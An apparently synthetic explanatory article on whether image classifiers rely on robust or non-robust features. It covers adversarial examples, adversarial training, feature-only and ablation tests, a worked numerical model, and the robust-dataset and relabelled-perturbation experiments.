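# Testing whether neural networks rely on robust or non-robust features by evaluating them on one kind of feature alone

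## Robust features, non-robust features and tests on one kind alone

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right labels on a big collection of labelled pictures, but it does not specify which patterns the network should use. The network can use any pattern that tends to occur with the label, such as the outline of a dog, the grain of its fur, or a faint regularity in the pixels that no person would notice.

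Researchers call a pattern that predicts a picture's label a robust feature if it still predicts the label after any small change to the picture, and a non-robust feature if some well-chosen small change can cancel or reverse it. To find out which kind a network relies on, they build pictures in which only one kind predicts the label, then train or test a network on those pictures. Such an experiment is a feature-only evaluation.

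### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The distinction between robust and non-robust features grew out of work on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input with a very small change, called an adversarial perturbation, calculated to make a network give a wrong answer. The changed picture usually looks the same to a person.

Changes too small to see in any one pixel can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. To explain this, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts with the simplest classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are n input numbers, the weights have an average size of m, and an attacker may change each number by at most ε (epsilon). If the attacker changes every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε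 · m · n. While ε stays fixed, n grows with the size of the picture, so the total change grows with it.

Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the network's error. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the same kind of network on both altered and clean digits lowered the error rate on altered digits to 17.9%. Training it on digits with random noise of the same size lowered the rate only to 86.2%. The network is fooled by the direction of the change, and random noise almost never points in that direction.

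The usual attack now takes many small steps instead of one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for this method, projected gradient descent or PGD. Each step has the form

x(next) = Π[ x(now) + α · sign(gradient of the loss) ]

The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, α is the step size, and Π is projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region around the original picture back to the nearest permitted point. The limit ε commonly applies to either the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the L2 (straight-line) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A typical L-infinity limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

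Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, the aim is to find weights θ that minimise

E[ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over pictures x with labels y, L is the loss and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces. The scheme works only if PGD comes close to the true maximum. As evidence that it does, the team ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. That does not exclude a rare, much worse perturbation somewhere, but gradient-based search did not find one.

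On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their best network in 2017 classified 46% of pictures correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. In *VanillaBench*, a survey of published models by Bunzel (2026), the best figure is 75.28%, under a standard battery of attacks at 8/255. That network gets 93.6% of ordinary pictures right, while the best standard network (one trained only for accuracy on ordinary pictures) gets 99.5%. Bunzel also compared robust networks with standard ones of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures, depending on the dataset and the attack. Adversarial training evidently makes networks lose something that helps with ordinary pictures.

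### The 2019 definitions

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the data that are real and predictive but fragile. Their definitions are for two-class problems, where the label y is +1 or −1.

A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry a picture looks. For convenience, each feature is shifted and scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In a neural network, the features are usually the units of the representation layer, which comes just before the final linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sign of the total.

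A feature is **useful** if it correlates with the correct label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature points to the right class and negative when it points to the wrong one, so a useful feature points to the right class on average. The feature's usefulness is the largest ρ that satisfies the inequality.

A useful feature is **robustly useful**, or robust for short, if the correlation survives an attack:

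E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted perturbations of x. For each picture, the attacker picks the perturbation that most reduces the feature's agreement with the correct label, and the feature must still agree with the label on average.

A **useful non-robust feature** has a usefulness clearly above zero but does not meet the robust condition for any γ ≥ 0, so its average correlation with the label becomes negative under attack.

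Standard training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, because using any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss. Under adversarial training, a non-robust feature raises the loss when the attack reverses it, so the network learns not to use it. On this account, an adversarial perturbation works by flipping features that predict the label in ordinary images. The account also explains transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another, because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example arises in this way.

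"Robust" here is relative to the set Δ and does not mean "what people see". Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four strong robust classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to set it against another classifier, which is chance. The majority view of other people matched those choices 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. This is a harsh test, since the pictures were made to target the classifiers being tested. But 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures also agreed with people less often (67.3%) than people agreed with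 one another (81.3%).

The definition has a further weakness, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out. For a linear feature, which is a weighted sum of the input numbers, he showed that

usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε × (size of the weights ÷ spread of the feature)

where the size is the sum of the absolute weights if the limit is L-infinity, and the spread is the feature's standard deviation before rescaling. Now mix a robust, useful feature with a useless one that tiny changes can move a long way. The mixture still correlates with the label, and an attack can reverse it, so it counts as useful and non-robust. Yet all of its predictive value comes from the robust ingredient. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition lets such mixtures in, and replied that their experiments do not, because a network trained on flipped mixtures would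 have failed on ordinary test pictures. If that is right, the case for non-robust features as a separate source of information rests on the experiments more than on the definition.

### Presence, sufficiency and use

Suppose that a faint pixel pattern predicts whether a photograph shows a frog or a truck. This raises three separate questions: whether the pattern is present in the data, whether it is enough to classify by, and whether a particular trained network uses it. The literature sometimes presents an answer to one as an answer to another.

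Presence is a property of the dataset, and the usefulness formula measures it without involving any network. Sufficiency is how accurate some classifier could be using the pattern alone. Use is whether a particular trained network's answers on ordinary pictures depend on the pattern.

A network can fail to use a pattern that is present in the data and sufficient to predict the label. In the experiments of *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks trained on data with several predictive features tended to favour the one that was easiest to read out from the untrained network. They sometimes suppressed others that predicted the label perfectly, though a simple readout could often still partly recover the suppressed features from the network's internal values.

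So reading a feature out of a network does not show whether the network uses it either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites an extreme case, in which untrained one-layer networks with suitable random weights allow a readout of every pairwise AND of their inputs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the same distinction for brains, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many visual areas but only some of those areas predict how the person will categorise it. They advise changing or removing the information and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected.

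Feature-only evaluation has two forms, which test different things. In one, researchers train a new network on inputs that carry only the chosen feature, then test it on ordinary pictures, as Ilyas and his co-authors did in 2019 with their altered training sets. A good score shows that the feature is present in ordinary pictures and is enough to reach that accuracy. It is weaker evidence that a network trained on ordinary pictures uses the feature, because the new network had nothing else to learn from, and a network with every feature available might have learned something different.

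In the other form, researchers test a trained network, without changing it, on inputs that carry only the chosen feature. This tests the network of interest directly, but the inputs look unlike anything in the training data. A low score may mean that the network does not use the feature, or just that it handles unfamiliar inputs poorly.

### Ablation and injection

Researchers usually test a trained network by removing a feature (ablation) or adding it to an input that lacked it (injection). Ablation shows whether the network needs the feature for its answer, while injection shows whether the feature is enough to produce that answer.

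*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to swapping internal values between two runs of a network, uses two toy circuits to illustrate the difference between removing a component and adding one. In an OR circuit, C is active if A or B is active. If both are active, removing A changes nothing because B keeps C active, but adding A to an input that lacks both activates C. Someone who only removes components will therefore conclude that A does not matter. In an AND circuit, C needs both A and B. Removing A turns C off, but adding A to an input that lacks both does nothing, so someone who only adds components will miss A.

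Image classifiers can easily contain OR circuits, in which any one of several components can produce the answer alone, because a photograph of a dog typically offers many clues to the same label. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified network that the effect of inserting a component and the effect of removing it are separate quantities, and that neither limits the other without further assumptions. They differ because of redundancy: each component in an OR circuit passes an insertion test but appears unnecessary when it alone is removed.

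Inserting a feature and removing it can have effects of different strength in real networks. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) studied an internal direction in two language models, Llama and Gemma, that separates names the model knows from names it does not. Che and Li copied the direction's value between matched questions and measured how often the model declined to answer. In Llama, inserting the value had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, while in Gemma removal had the stronger effect. Che and Li also insist on using values that occur with natural inputs. One published feature changed Gemma's behaviour dramatically when they pushed it far outside its natural range, but barely changed it within that range. The same caution applies to images. An attack that drives a feature to a value no photograph produces shows that the feature can control the answer, but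 not that the network relies on it for photographs.

### A worked example

A small model makes it possible to compute all of these quantities exactly. It follows Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, with numbers chosen for the purpose. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input has 401 coordinates:

- One strong coordinate equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise.
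- Each of 400 weak coordinates is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0.15 · y and standard deviation 1.

The sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label only 56% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 400 matches it 99.87% of the time. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√400 = 0.05, so its mean of 0.15 lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero.

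The classifier takes the sign of (0.018 × the strong coordinate + the average of the weak ones). The weight 0.018 is very close to the best possible weight, ln 9 / 120. On full inputs, this sum has a mean in the direction of the label of 0.168 (3.36 standard deviations from zero) when the strong coordinate is right and 0.132 (2.64 standard deviations) when it is wrong. The overall accuracy is 99.92%.

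If an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to 0.3, the average of the weak coordinates moves from 0.15 on the correct side to 0.15 on the wrong side, and the strong coordinate contributes too little to make up for it. Accuracy drops to 0.27%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this model, any classifier that errs on a fraction d of ordinary inputs gets at most a fraction 9d of attacked inputs right. Here that limit is 0.69%, which agrees with the result. A classifier that used only the strong coordinate would score 90% with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.3 cannot change the sign of +1 or −1.

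Under the 2019 definitions, the strong coordinate is robust because its usefulness is 0.8 and falls to 0.5 under attack. The average of the weak coordinates, rescaled to unit variance, is useful but non-robust because its usefulness falls from 0.95 to −0.95 under attack. If the attack limit were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the average would still have a usefulness of 0.32 under attack and would count as robust.

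One way to test whether the classifier uses the strong coordinate is to evaluate it on that coordinate alone. But the classifier takes 401 numbers as input, so the other 400 still need values.

| Coordinates kept | What fills the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | – | 99.92% |
| Strong only | Zeros | 90.00% |
| Strong only | Each weak coordinate copied from a different random example | 61.13% |
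| Strong only | All weak coordinates copied from one random example | 50.15% |
| Weak only | Zero | 99.87% |
| Weak only | Strong coordinate copied from a random example | 99.77% |

With zeros in the gap, the classifier scores 90%, the highest score possible from the strong coordinate, so it seems to make full use of that coordinate. With the weak coordinates of one other example in the gap, it does no better than chance, because half of the time the other example has the opposite label, and its 400 weak coordinates then almost always outweigh the strong one. Drawing each weak coordinate from a different example removes that shared signal and leaves only noise, which outweighs the strong coordinate on many inputs but not all.

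All of these scores are correct. When the gap is filled with zeros, nothing competes with the strong coordinate, so any positive weight on it, however small, would give exactly 90%. That score therefore shows the sign of the weight but not its size. Copied coordinates do compete with the strong one, and the score falls to 50%. A classifier that gave the strong coordinate a weight of 1 would score 90% under all three fills, so the fall shows that this classifier gives it very little weight. Ablation supports this conclusion, since setting the strong coordinate to zero lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points and reversing its sign changes the answer on only about 0.4% of inputs.

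A new classifier trained on the strong coordinate alone would also reach 90% accuracy. This shows that the coordinate is enough to reach that accuracy, but the result would hold even if the original classifier had ignored the coordinate.

### What to put in place of a missing feature

This problem is worse for photographs, because no pixel value means "nothing here". Even a black patch is a kind of object. The main options are zeros, noise, the average over many inputs, or values from another input, as they are for a network's internal values. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zeros and noise can take a network far from its usual range of values. Averages and values from other inputs stay closer to that range, and they delete only the information that varies between inputs. In the worked example, the average of every weak coordinate is zero, so filling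 with averages would also give 90%. In a real network, filling with zeros and filling with averages can give very different results.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much the choice of fill matters in a small language model. He picked out the components that contributed most to a prediction, traced the components that fed them, kept only this set and replaced the rest. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when he filled with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with values from another input. When he instead replaced this set and kept the rest, the fill mattered far less, and the prediction changed in 81%, 74% and 75% of cases. Oskin's explanation for the high score with zeros is similar to the one for the 90% above. Most of what the other components contribute counts against the predicted word, and filling with zeros removes it. The worked example shows the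 same asymmetry. Removing the strong coordinate gives nearly the same result under either fill, while keeping only that coordinate gives anything from 50% to 90%.

Image classifiers are known to suffer from missingness bias, a systematic shift in a network's predictions when parts of the input are blank. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out regions unrelated to the tumour changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still fully visible. Across many scans, the errors were skewed towards "healthy". A researcher who used black patches to isolate the tumour could easily conclude that the network does not rely on it.

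There are three ways to stop blank regions from disturbing the network, each with a drawback. Realistic filler, such as the output of an image generator, keeps the picture natural but can add artefacts. Sridhar and colleagues apply a small linear adjustment to the network's output scores, fitted so that its answers on masked pictures match its answers on whole ones. Others retrain the network on masked pictures until blank regions no longer disturb it. Retraining changes the weights, though, so the retrained network may score well by using a feature that the original network never used.

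## Training on images rebuilt from a robust network's features

If standard networks are vulnerable because ordinary pictures contain useful non-robust features, then a network trained on pictures without such features should be robust, even without adversarial training. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt every CIFAR-10 training picture so that, as far as possible, only the features of a robust network predicted the label. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the standard way and attacked it on ordinary test pictures.

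### Building the robust dataset

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the non-robust ones, so the team used a robust network as a filter. It was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, adversarially trained against L2 perturbations of up to 0.5 (with pixel values between 0 and 1). Write g(x) for the values in its representation layer when the input is x. To rebuild a picture x with label y, the procedure is:

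1. Pick another training picture at random, ignoring its label.
2. Measure the straight-line distance between its representation and g(x).
3. Change its pixels by a small step in the direction that most reduces this distance, keeping every pixel value valid.
4. Repeat step 3 until 1,000 steps are complete.
5. Store the result, x_r, with the label y.

The network's final classifier takes only the representation as input, so its output for x_r is close to its output for x. The features of the robust network therefore stay about as useful as they were. The aim for all other features is that they become useless:

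E[ y · f(x_r) ] = E[ y · f(x) ] if the robust network uses f, and 0 otherwise

The random starting picture makes the other features useless, although no step acts on them directly. Suppose x shows a dog and the starting picture shows a truck. The finished picture may keep the truck's faint pixel patterns but have the label "dog". The next dog picture may start from a frog, a ship or another dog. Over the whole dataset, truck patterns occur about equally often with every label, so they don't help predict the label. Starting from x itself would not work, because the distance would already be zero and the picture would never change.

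This reasoning assumes, as Ilyas and colleagues state, that matching the robust network's features leaves all other features as they were in the starting picture. If the steps that add a dog's robust features also add some of its non-robust ones, those non-robust features will predict the label again. The robust network is also an imperfect filter. It loses about 8 percentage points of accuracy under attacks of size 0.25, so some of its own features are probably fragile, and the procedure copies those too.

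In the previous section's worked example, the same procedure would keep the strong coordinate and copy all 400 weak ones from a random example. The weak coordinates would then not help predict the label, so a new classifier trained on the results would rely on the strong one, which would make it robust.

### The control and the results

Rebuilt pictures differ from photographs in many ways, any of which might make a network more robust. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with a standard network instead of the robust one. The resulting pictures look more like their starting pictures than their targets, as one would expect if small changes can move a standard network's representation a long way. The team named this the non-robust dataset, although its labels are associated with whatever features the standard network uses, robust or not.

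They also built versions of both datasets by starting from random noise and taking 10,000 steps. All accuracies below are for ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and the attacks are L2 attacks.

| Training pictures | Training method | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Originals | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset, started from pictures | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
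| Robust dataset, started from noise | Standard | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Non-robust dataset, started from pictures | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Non-robust dataset, started from noise | Standard | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust dataset raised robust accuracy from 4% to 48%. The control network did slightly better on ordinary pictures but had almost no robustness, so the gain depends on which network supplied the representation and not on the rebuilding procedure alone.

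Starting from noise made little difference to the robust dataset at 0.25 and helped at 0.5. The help at 0.5 may come from the absence of leftover truck or frog patterns in noise, but the noise version also had ten times as many steps. The control did much worse when started from noise. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that its pictures were too unlike photographs for a network trained on them to do well on ordinary photographs.

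The team got the same results when they trained networks of other designs on the two datasets, which suggests that the rebuilt pictures don't simply encode the weights of the network that produced them. They accept that the experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, except that only the training pictures change.

Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, trained a ResNet-50 on the released robust dataset and got 84.75% accuracy on ordinary images, close to the original figure. They also trained on batches that mixed robust and ordinary images. Robustness to PGD rose sharply when a tenth of each batch was robust images. Even with nine tenths robust images, accuracy on ordinary images was only about 4 points below that of standard training.

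The robustness did not extend to other kinds of change. Wang and Horne searched for the most damaging combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to 3 pixels. Networks trained on the robust dataset were more vulnerable to this than networks trained on the original images. The robust network used to build the dataset had learned to withstand small L2 perturbations, and the features in the dataset are robust only to such perturbations.

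### The gap to adversarial training

Under attacks of size 0.25, the network trained on the robust dataset is 34 percentage points less accurate than the adversarially trained one. Little of this gap comes from its lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. Under attack, it still correctly classifies only 56% of the pictures it gets right without an attack, compared with 91% for the adversarially trained network.

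To find out where the robustness goes, Ilyas and colleagues attacked a network trained on the robust dataset on three sets of pictures:

- On the rebuilt pictures it had trained on, robust accuracy was 77.33%.
- On new rebuilt pictures, made from the CIFAR-10 test set, it was 62.49%.
- On ordinary test pictures, it was 48.27%.

They attributed the drop to two causes. The 15 points between the first two figures are a generalisation gap, the usual drop when a network is tested on new pictures of the same kind as those it trained on. The 14 points between the last two come from distribution shift, because ordinary photographs differ from rebuilt ones. Adversarial training avoids the shift almost entirely because it uses ordinary photographs with small perturbations. It also computes fresh perturbations throughout training, while the robust dataset is fixed.

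This explains the fall from 77% to 48%, but not why the first figure is only 77%. An attack of size 0.25 still fools the network on nearly a quarter of its own training pictures, even though non-robust features are supposed to be useless in them. Perhaps the matching step let some non-robust features through, or perhaps part of the vulnerability has nothing to do with predictive features. A 2026 study offers another explanation of the gap, discussed below with perturbations that fool one network but from which other networks learn nothing.

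### What the result says about standard networks

The experiment shows that adversarial vulnerability depends partly on the data. The architecture and training method were ordinary, and changing only the training images made the network much more robust. Replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) call the robust dataset a counterexample to any claim that a standard component, such as the ResNet architecture or the usual training algorithm, produces vulnerable networks regardless of the dataset.

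They also say they never meant to blame the data alone. A dataset can contain useful non-robust features that a given network does not learn, and only certain architectures may be able to learn some of them.

The experiment does not show whether a network trained on ordinary photographs uses robust features. The robust dataset shows only that CIFAR-10 contains such features and that they are enough for about 85% accuracy. A standard network's 4.5% robust accuracy has at least two possible explanations. The network might ignore robust features, or it might use them heavily but also use non-robust features that an attacker can change enough to outweigh them. The control cannot distinguish between these explanations because it copies the standard network's whole representation. A more direct method, covered in a later section, is to test an already trained standard network on robust-only pictures.

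Wang and Horne attacked a standard ResNet-34 at regular intervals during training. Among the images it classified correctly, the share that a PGD attack could make it misclassify increased slightly as accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, then levelled off. They took this as a sign that the network starts to use non-robust features to gain accuracy. This is weak evidence because a network can become easier to attack for other reasons. It also does not show how much the network uses robust features at any stage.

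### A re-test with stronger attacks

The 48% figure is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and also tried a different loss, and accuracy levelled off at 48.27% each time. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, doubted such figures after building their own robust dataset.

Their method, adv-KIP, optimises the training pictures directly. It uses kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new picture x from its similarity to each training picture:

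prediction = K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · Y

Here X is the set of training pictures, Y is their labels, and K is a similarity measure that corresponds to an infinitely wide neural network. The prediction is an explicit formula in X and Y, so one can calculate how changing any training picture would affect the error. The algorithm repeatedly attacks a batch of ordinary pictures with PGD, then adjusts the training pictures and labels to reduce the error on the attacked batch.

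Tsilivis and colleagues found that a small convolutional network trained on the optimised CIFAR-10 images resisted PGD but not AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, some of which do not use gradients. Under PGD at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the network scored 67%, compared with 31% for the same network trained adversarially. Under AutoAttack, it scored 0% and the adversarially trained network scored 26%.

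They next trained four networks on the robust dataset that Ilyas and colleagues had released, and found the same pattern with L2 attacks:

| Network | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.5 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.5 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 65.3% | 63.7% | 0.5% | 10.4% |
| AlexNet | 57.1% | 26.6% | 0.6% | 8.1% |
| VGG11 | 68.4% | 47.5% | 6.9% | 26.3% |
| ResNet20 | 72.4% | 35.7% | 0.2% | 7.2% |

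They identified overconfidence as the cause. During training, the networks come to assign almost all the probability to one class for nearly every image. On correctly classified images, the loss and its gradient shrink towards zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The small convolutional network kept 60% accuracy under the AutoAttack component that uses the ordinary training loss, this time at 8/255. A component whose loss does not shrink with confidence reduced accuracy to 0%, and a random search without gradients reduced it to 0.07%.

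Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that networks trained on the robust dataset are not really robust. Their evidence is strong for their own networks but applies less well to the original ResNet-50. Their networks were smaller and much less accurate, and some were trained for 2,000 passes through the data. They also chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy under PGD, which favours networks whose gradients have vanished. Ilyas and colleagues also tried a second loss, which compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the other classes, so overconfidence should not have disabled it.

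Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) got a more favourable result in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* when they re-tested the released dataset by training a standard ResNet-18 further on it. Under AutoAttack, the network scored 36% at an L-infinity limit of 2/255 and 15% at 4/255, compared with 6% and 0.02% for a network trained on the original images. The dataset can produce some real robustness, but the amount depends heavily on how the network is trained. The section on self-supervised learning covers further strong attacks on such networks.

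### Other attempts to get robustness from data alone

None of the later attempts closed the gap to adversarial training. The strongest result on full-sized datasets is from Wu and colleagues. Their algorithm repeatedly updates a classifier on the current training pictures, attacks it on the original pictures, and changes the training pictures to reduce its error under attack. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on the resulting pictures scored 59.5% under AutoAttack at an L2 limit of 0.25. This is above the 48% for the 2019 dataset, which was measured with PGD, but well below the 82% that Ilyas and colleagues got by adversarially training a larger network. The ResNet-18 had also already been trained on ordinary pictures, so the robust pictures were not its only source of features.

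Wu and colleagues analyzed their objective in the model behind the worked example, which has one strong coordinate and many weak ones. They proved that the best training set under this objective keeps the strong coordinate and sets every weak one to a constant. A linear classifier trained on it gives the weak coordinates no weight, so its accuracy under attack equals the reliability of the strong coordinate.

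One of their comparison datasets makes the 48% harder to interpret. They attacked a standard network once, kept the correct labels on the attacked pictures, and tuned a standard network on this fixed set. The tuned network scored 47% under AutoAttack at 0.25, with no robust network involved. The attack had pushed the pictures' non-robust features towards wrong classes, so those features predicted the correct label poorly. A similar score can therefore come from making non-robust features misleading as well as from filtering them out.

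Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic pictures per class. Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, tried to make networks trained on such pictures robust. They recorded how a network's weights changed during adversarial training, then optimised the pictures so that standard training on them would move the weights along the same path. At first this lowered accuracy and brought no robustness, because the weights change too abruptly in adversarial training for a few pictures to reproduce the path. Replacing the weights at each step with a running average smoothed the path and improved robustness. However, their main comparison uses a ten-step PGD attack, and the networks of Tsilivis and colleagues also did well against PGD.

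In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) focus the optimisation on the pictures whose classification an attack can most easily change. A small network trained on 50 synthetic pictures per class reached 64.7% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 22.5% at an L-infinity limit of 2/255 and 3.6% at 4/255. D4M, a distillation method that uses an image generator, reached 21.8% at 2/255 in the same comparison. At 8/255, Li and colleagues' network scored 2.6% under PGD, while the best adversarially trained network in Bunzel's survey scores 75% at that limit.

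## Training on images labelled by their adversarial perturbation

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse of the robust-dataset experiment. They perturbed each training picture slightly until a standard network classified it as another class, then relabelled it as that class. Nearly every label in the resulting dataset looks wrong to a person. A new network trained on this dataset still classified ordinary, correctly labelled pictures far better than chance.

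### Building the datasets

For each picture x with label y, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class t and ran 100 steps of PGD to find

x_adv = the picture within distance ε of x that minimises L(x_adv, t)

where L is the loss of a standard network trained on the original pictures. They stored x_adv with the label t and discarded y. The L2 limit was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a part of ImageNet sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

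They chose the targets in two ways. With **random targets**, t is equally likely to be any class, so one picture of a dog might be labelled "ship" and the next "frog". The perturbation is too small to reverse robust features, so both pictures still have the robust features of a dog. Those features occur about equally often with every label, so they hardly help to predict it. Only the non-robust features, which the perturbation has pushed towards t, should predict the label.

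With **fixed targets**, t is always the next class in the dataset's list, so every cat image is labelled "deer" and every dog image "frog". Robust features now predict the training label very well, but a network that learns to answer "deer" whenever it detects a cat will misclassify ordinary images of cats.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
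| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

All of these scores are for ordinary test pictures with their correct labels. Without the perturbations, a network trained on random targets would learn nothing and score about 10% on CIFAR-10, while one trained on fixed targets would learn to be wrong almost every time. The new networks must therefore have learned about the real classes from the perturbations. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, they still scored 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones.

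The ImageNet scores are less impressive than they look, because 118 of the 203 original classes in Restricted ImageNet are dogs, and a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Even so, with fixed targets no training picture of a dog was labelled "dog", and a network must recognise at least a third of the dogs to score 64.4%.

Later teams got similar results on CIFAR-10, though the figures depend on the network and training settings. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, report 62.0% and 33.4%, and Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, report 77.1% and 42.8%.

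As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations with a robust network instead of a standard one. Small perturbations barely change a robust network's features, so these images should contain few non-robust features that indicate t. Networks trained on them reached 25.2% accuracy with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. These accuracies were measured at the end of training and had been higher earlier. The team had no fair way to choose a better stopping point because any held-out images would have had the same altered labels.

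### Which features the new network prefers

The fixed-target dataset can also measure which kind of feature a network relies on more, because two rules fit its labels. A network can answer with the class indicated by the non-robust features, or it can recognise the object by its robust features and answer with the next class in the list. On an ordinary picture of a cat, the first rule gives "cat" and the second gives "deer". Ilyas and colleagues therefore scored the trained networks on ordinary test pictures against both the correct labels and labels shifted by one class.

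| Network used to compute the perturbations | Correct label (non-robust rule) | Next label (robust rule) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% | 40.1% |
| Robust | 5.8% | 65.5% | 28.7% |

When both kinds of feature predicted the label, the network followed the non-robust ones nearly three times as often as the robust ones. In the control, where the non-robust features were weak, a network learned the shifted rule well, so the difficulty of learning that rule doesn't explain the result. Engstrom and colleagues argue that if PGD added only a small amount of non-robust features, as had been suggested, the network would mostly have followed the robust rule.

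A network trained on ordinary photographs may not show the same preference for non-robust features. PGD takes 100 steps to make the standard network as confident as possible in t, which probably makes those features stronger than they are in a typical photograph.

The preference also varies with the dataset and the type of perturbation. Kumano and his co-authors trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using three limits on the perturbation. Each cell gives the accuracy on ordinary test pictures, first for random targets and then for fixed ones.

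| Dataset | L2 limit | L-infinity limit | Only a few pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% / 38.4% | 89.1% / 10.3% | 28.4% / 0.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% / 25.1% | 61.4% / 22.9% | 10.5% / 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% / 42.8% | 77.2% / 51.5% | 54.9% / 16.8% |

A network learned something about MNIST digits from changes to a few pixels when nothing else predicted the label. With fixed targets, its accuracy fell to 0.7%, far below chance, as expected if it had instead learned to recognise the digit and answer with the next one. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with fixed targets scored well above chance under all three limits.

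### Robust feature leakage

A weakness of the random-target result is that a robust feature can end up slightly correlated with the new label. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift it toward the new label's class. With random targets, the feature has no prior correlation with the new label to offset this shift. Goh (2019) named and measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*.

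In the worked example from the first section, the strong coordinate is +1 or −1, and an attacker can shift it by 0.3 towards the target. With random targets, the shift raises the coordinate's average agreement with the label from 0 to 0.3, although its sign never changes. A linear classifier trained on this coordinate alone would therefore learn a positive weight and classify 90% of ordinary inputs correctly. With fixed targets, which in a two-class problem are always the opposite class, the agreement rises only from −0.8 to −0.5, so the classifier would learn a negative weight and classify 10% correctly.

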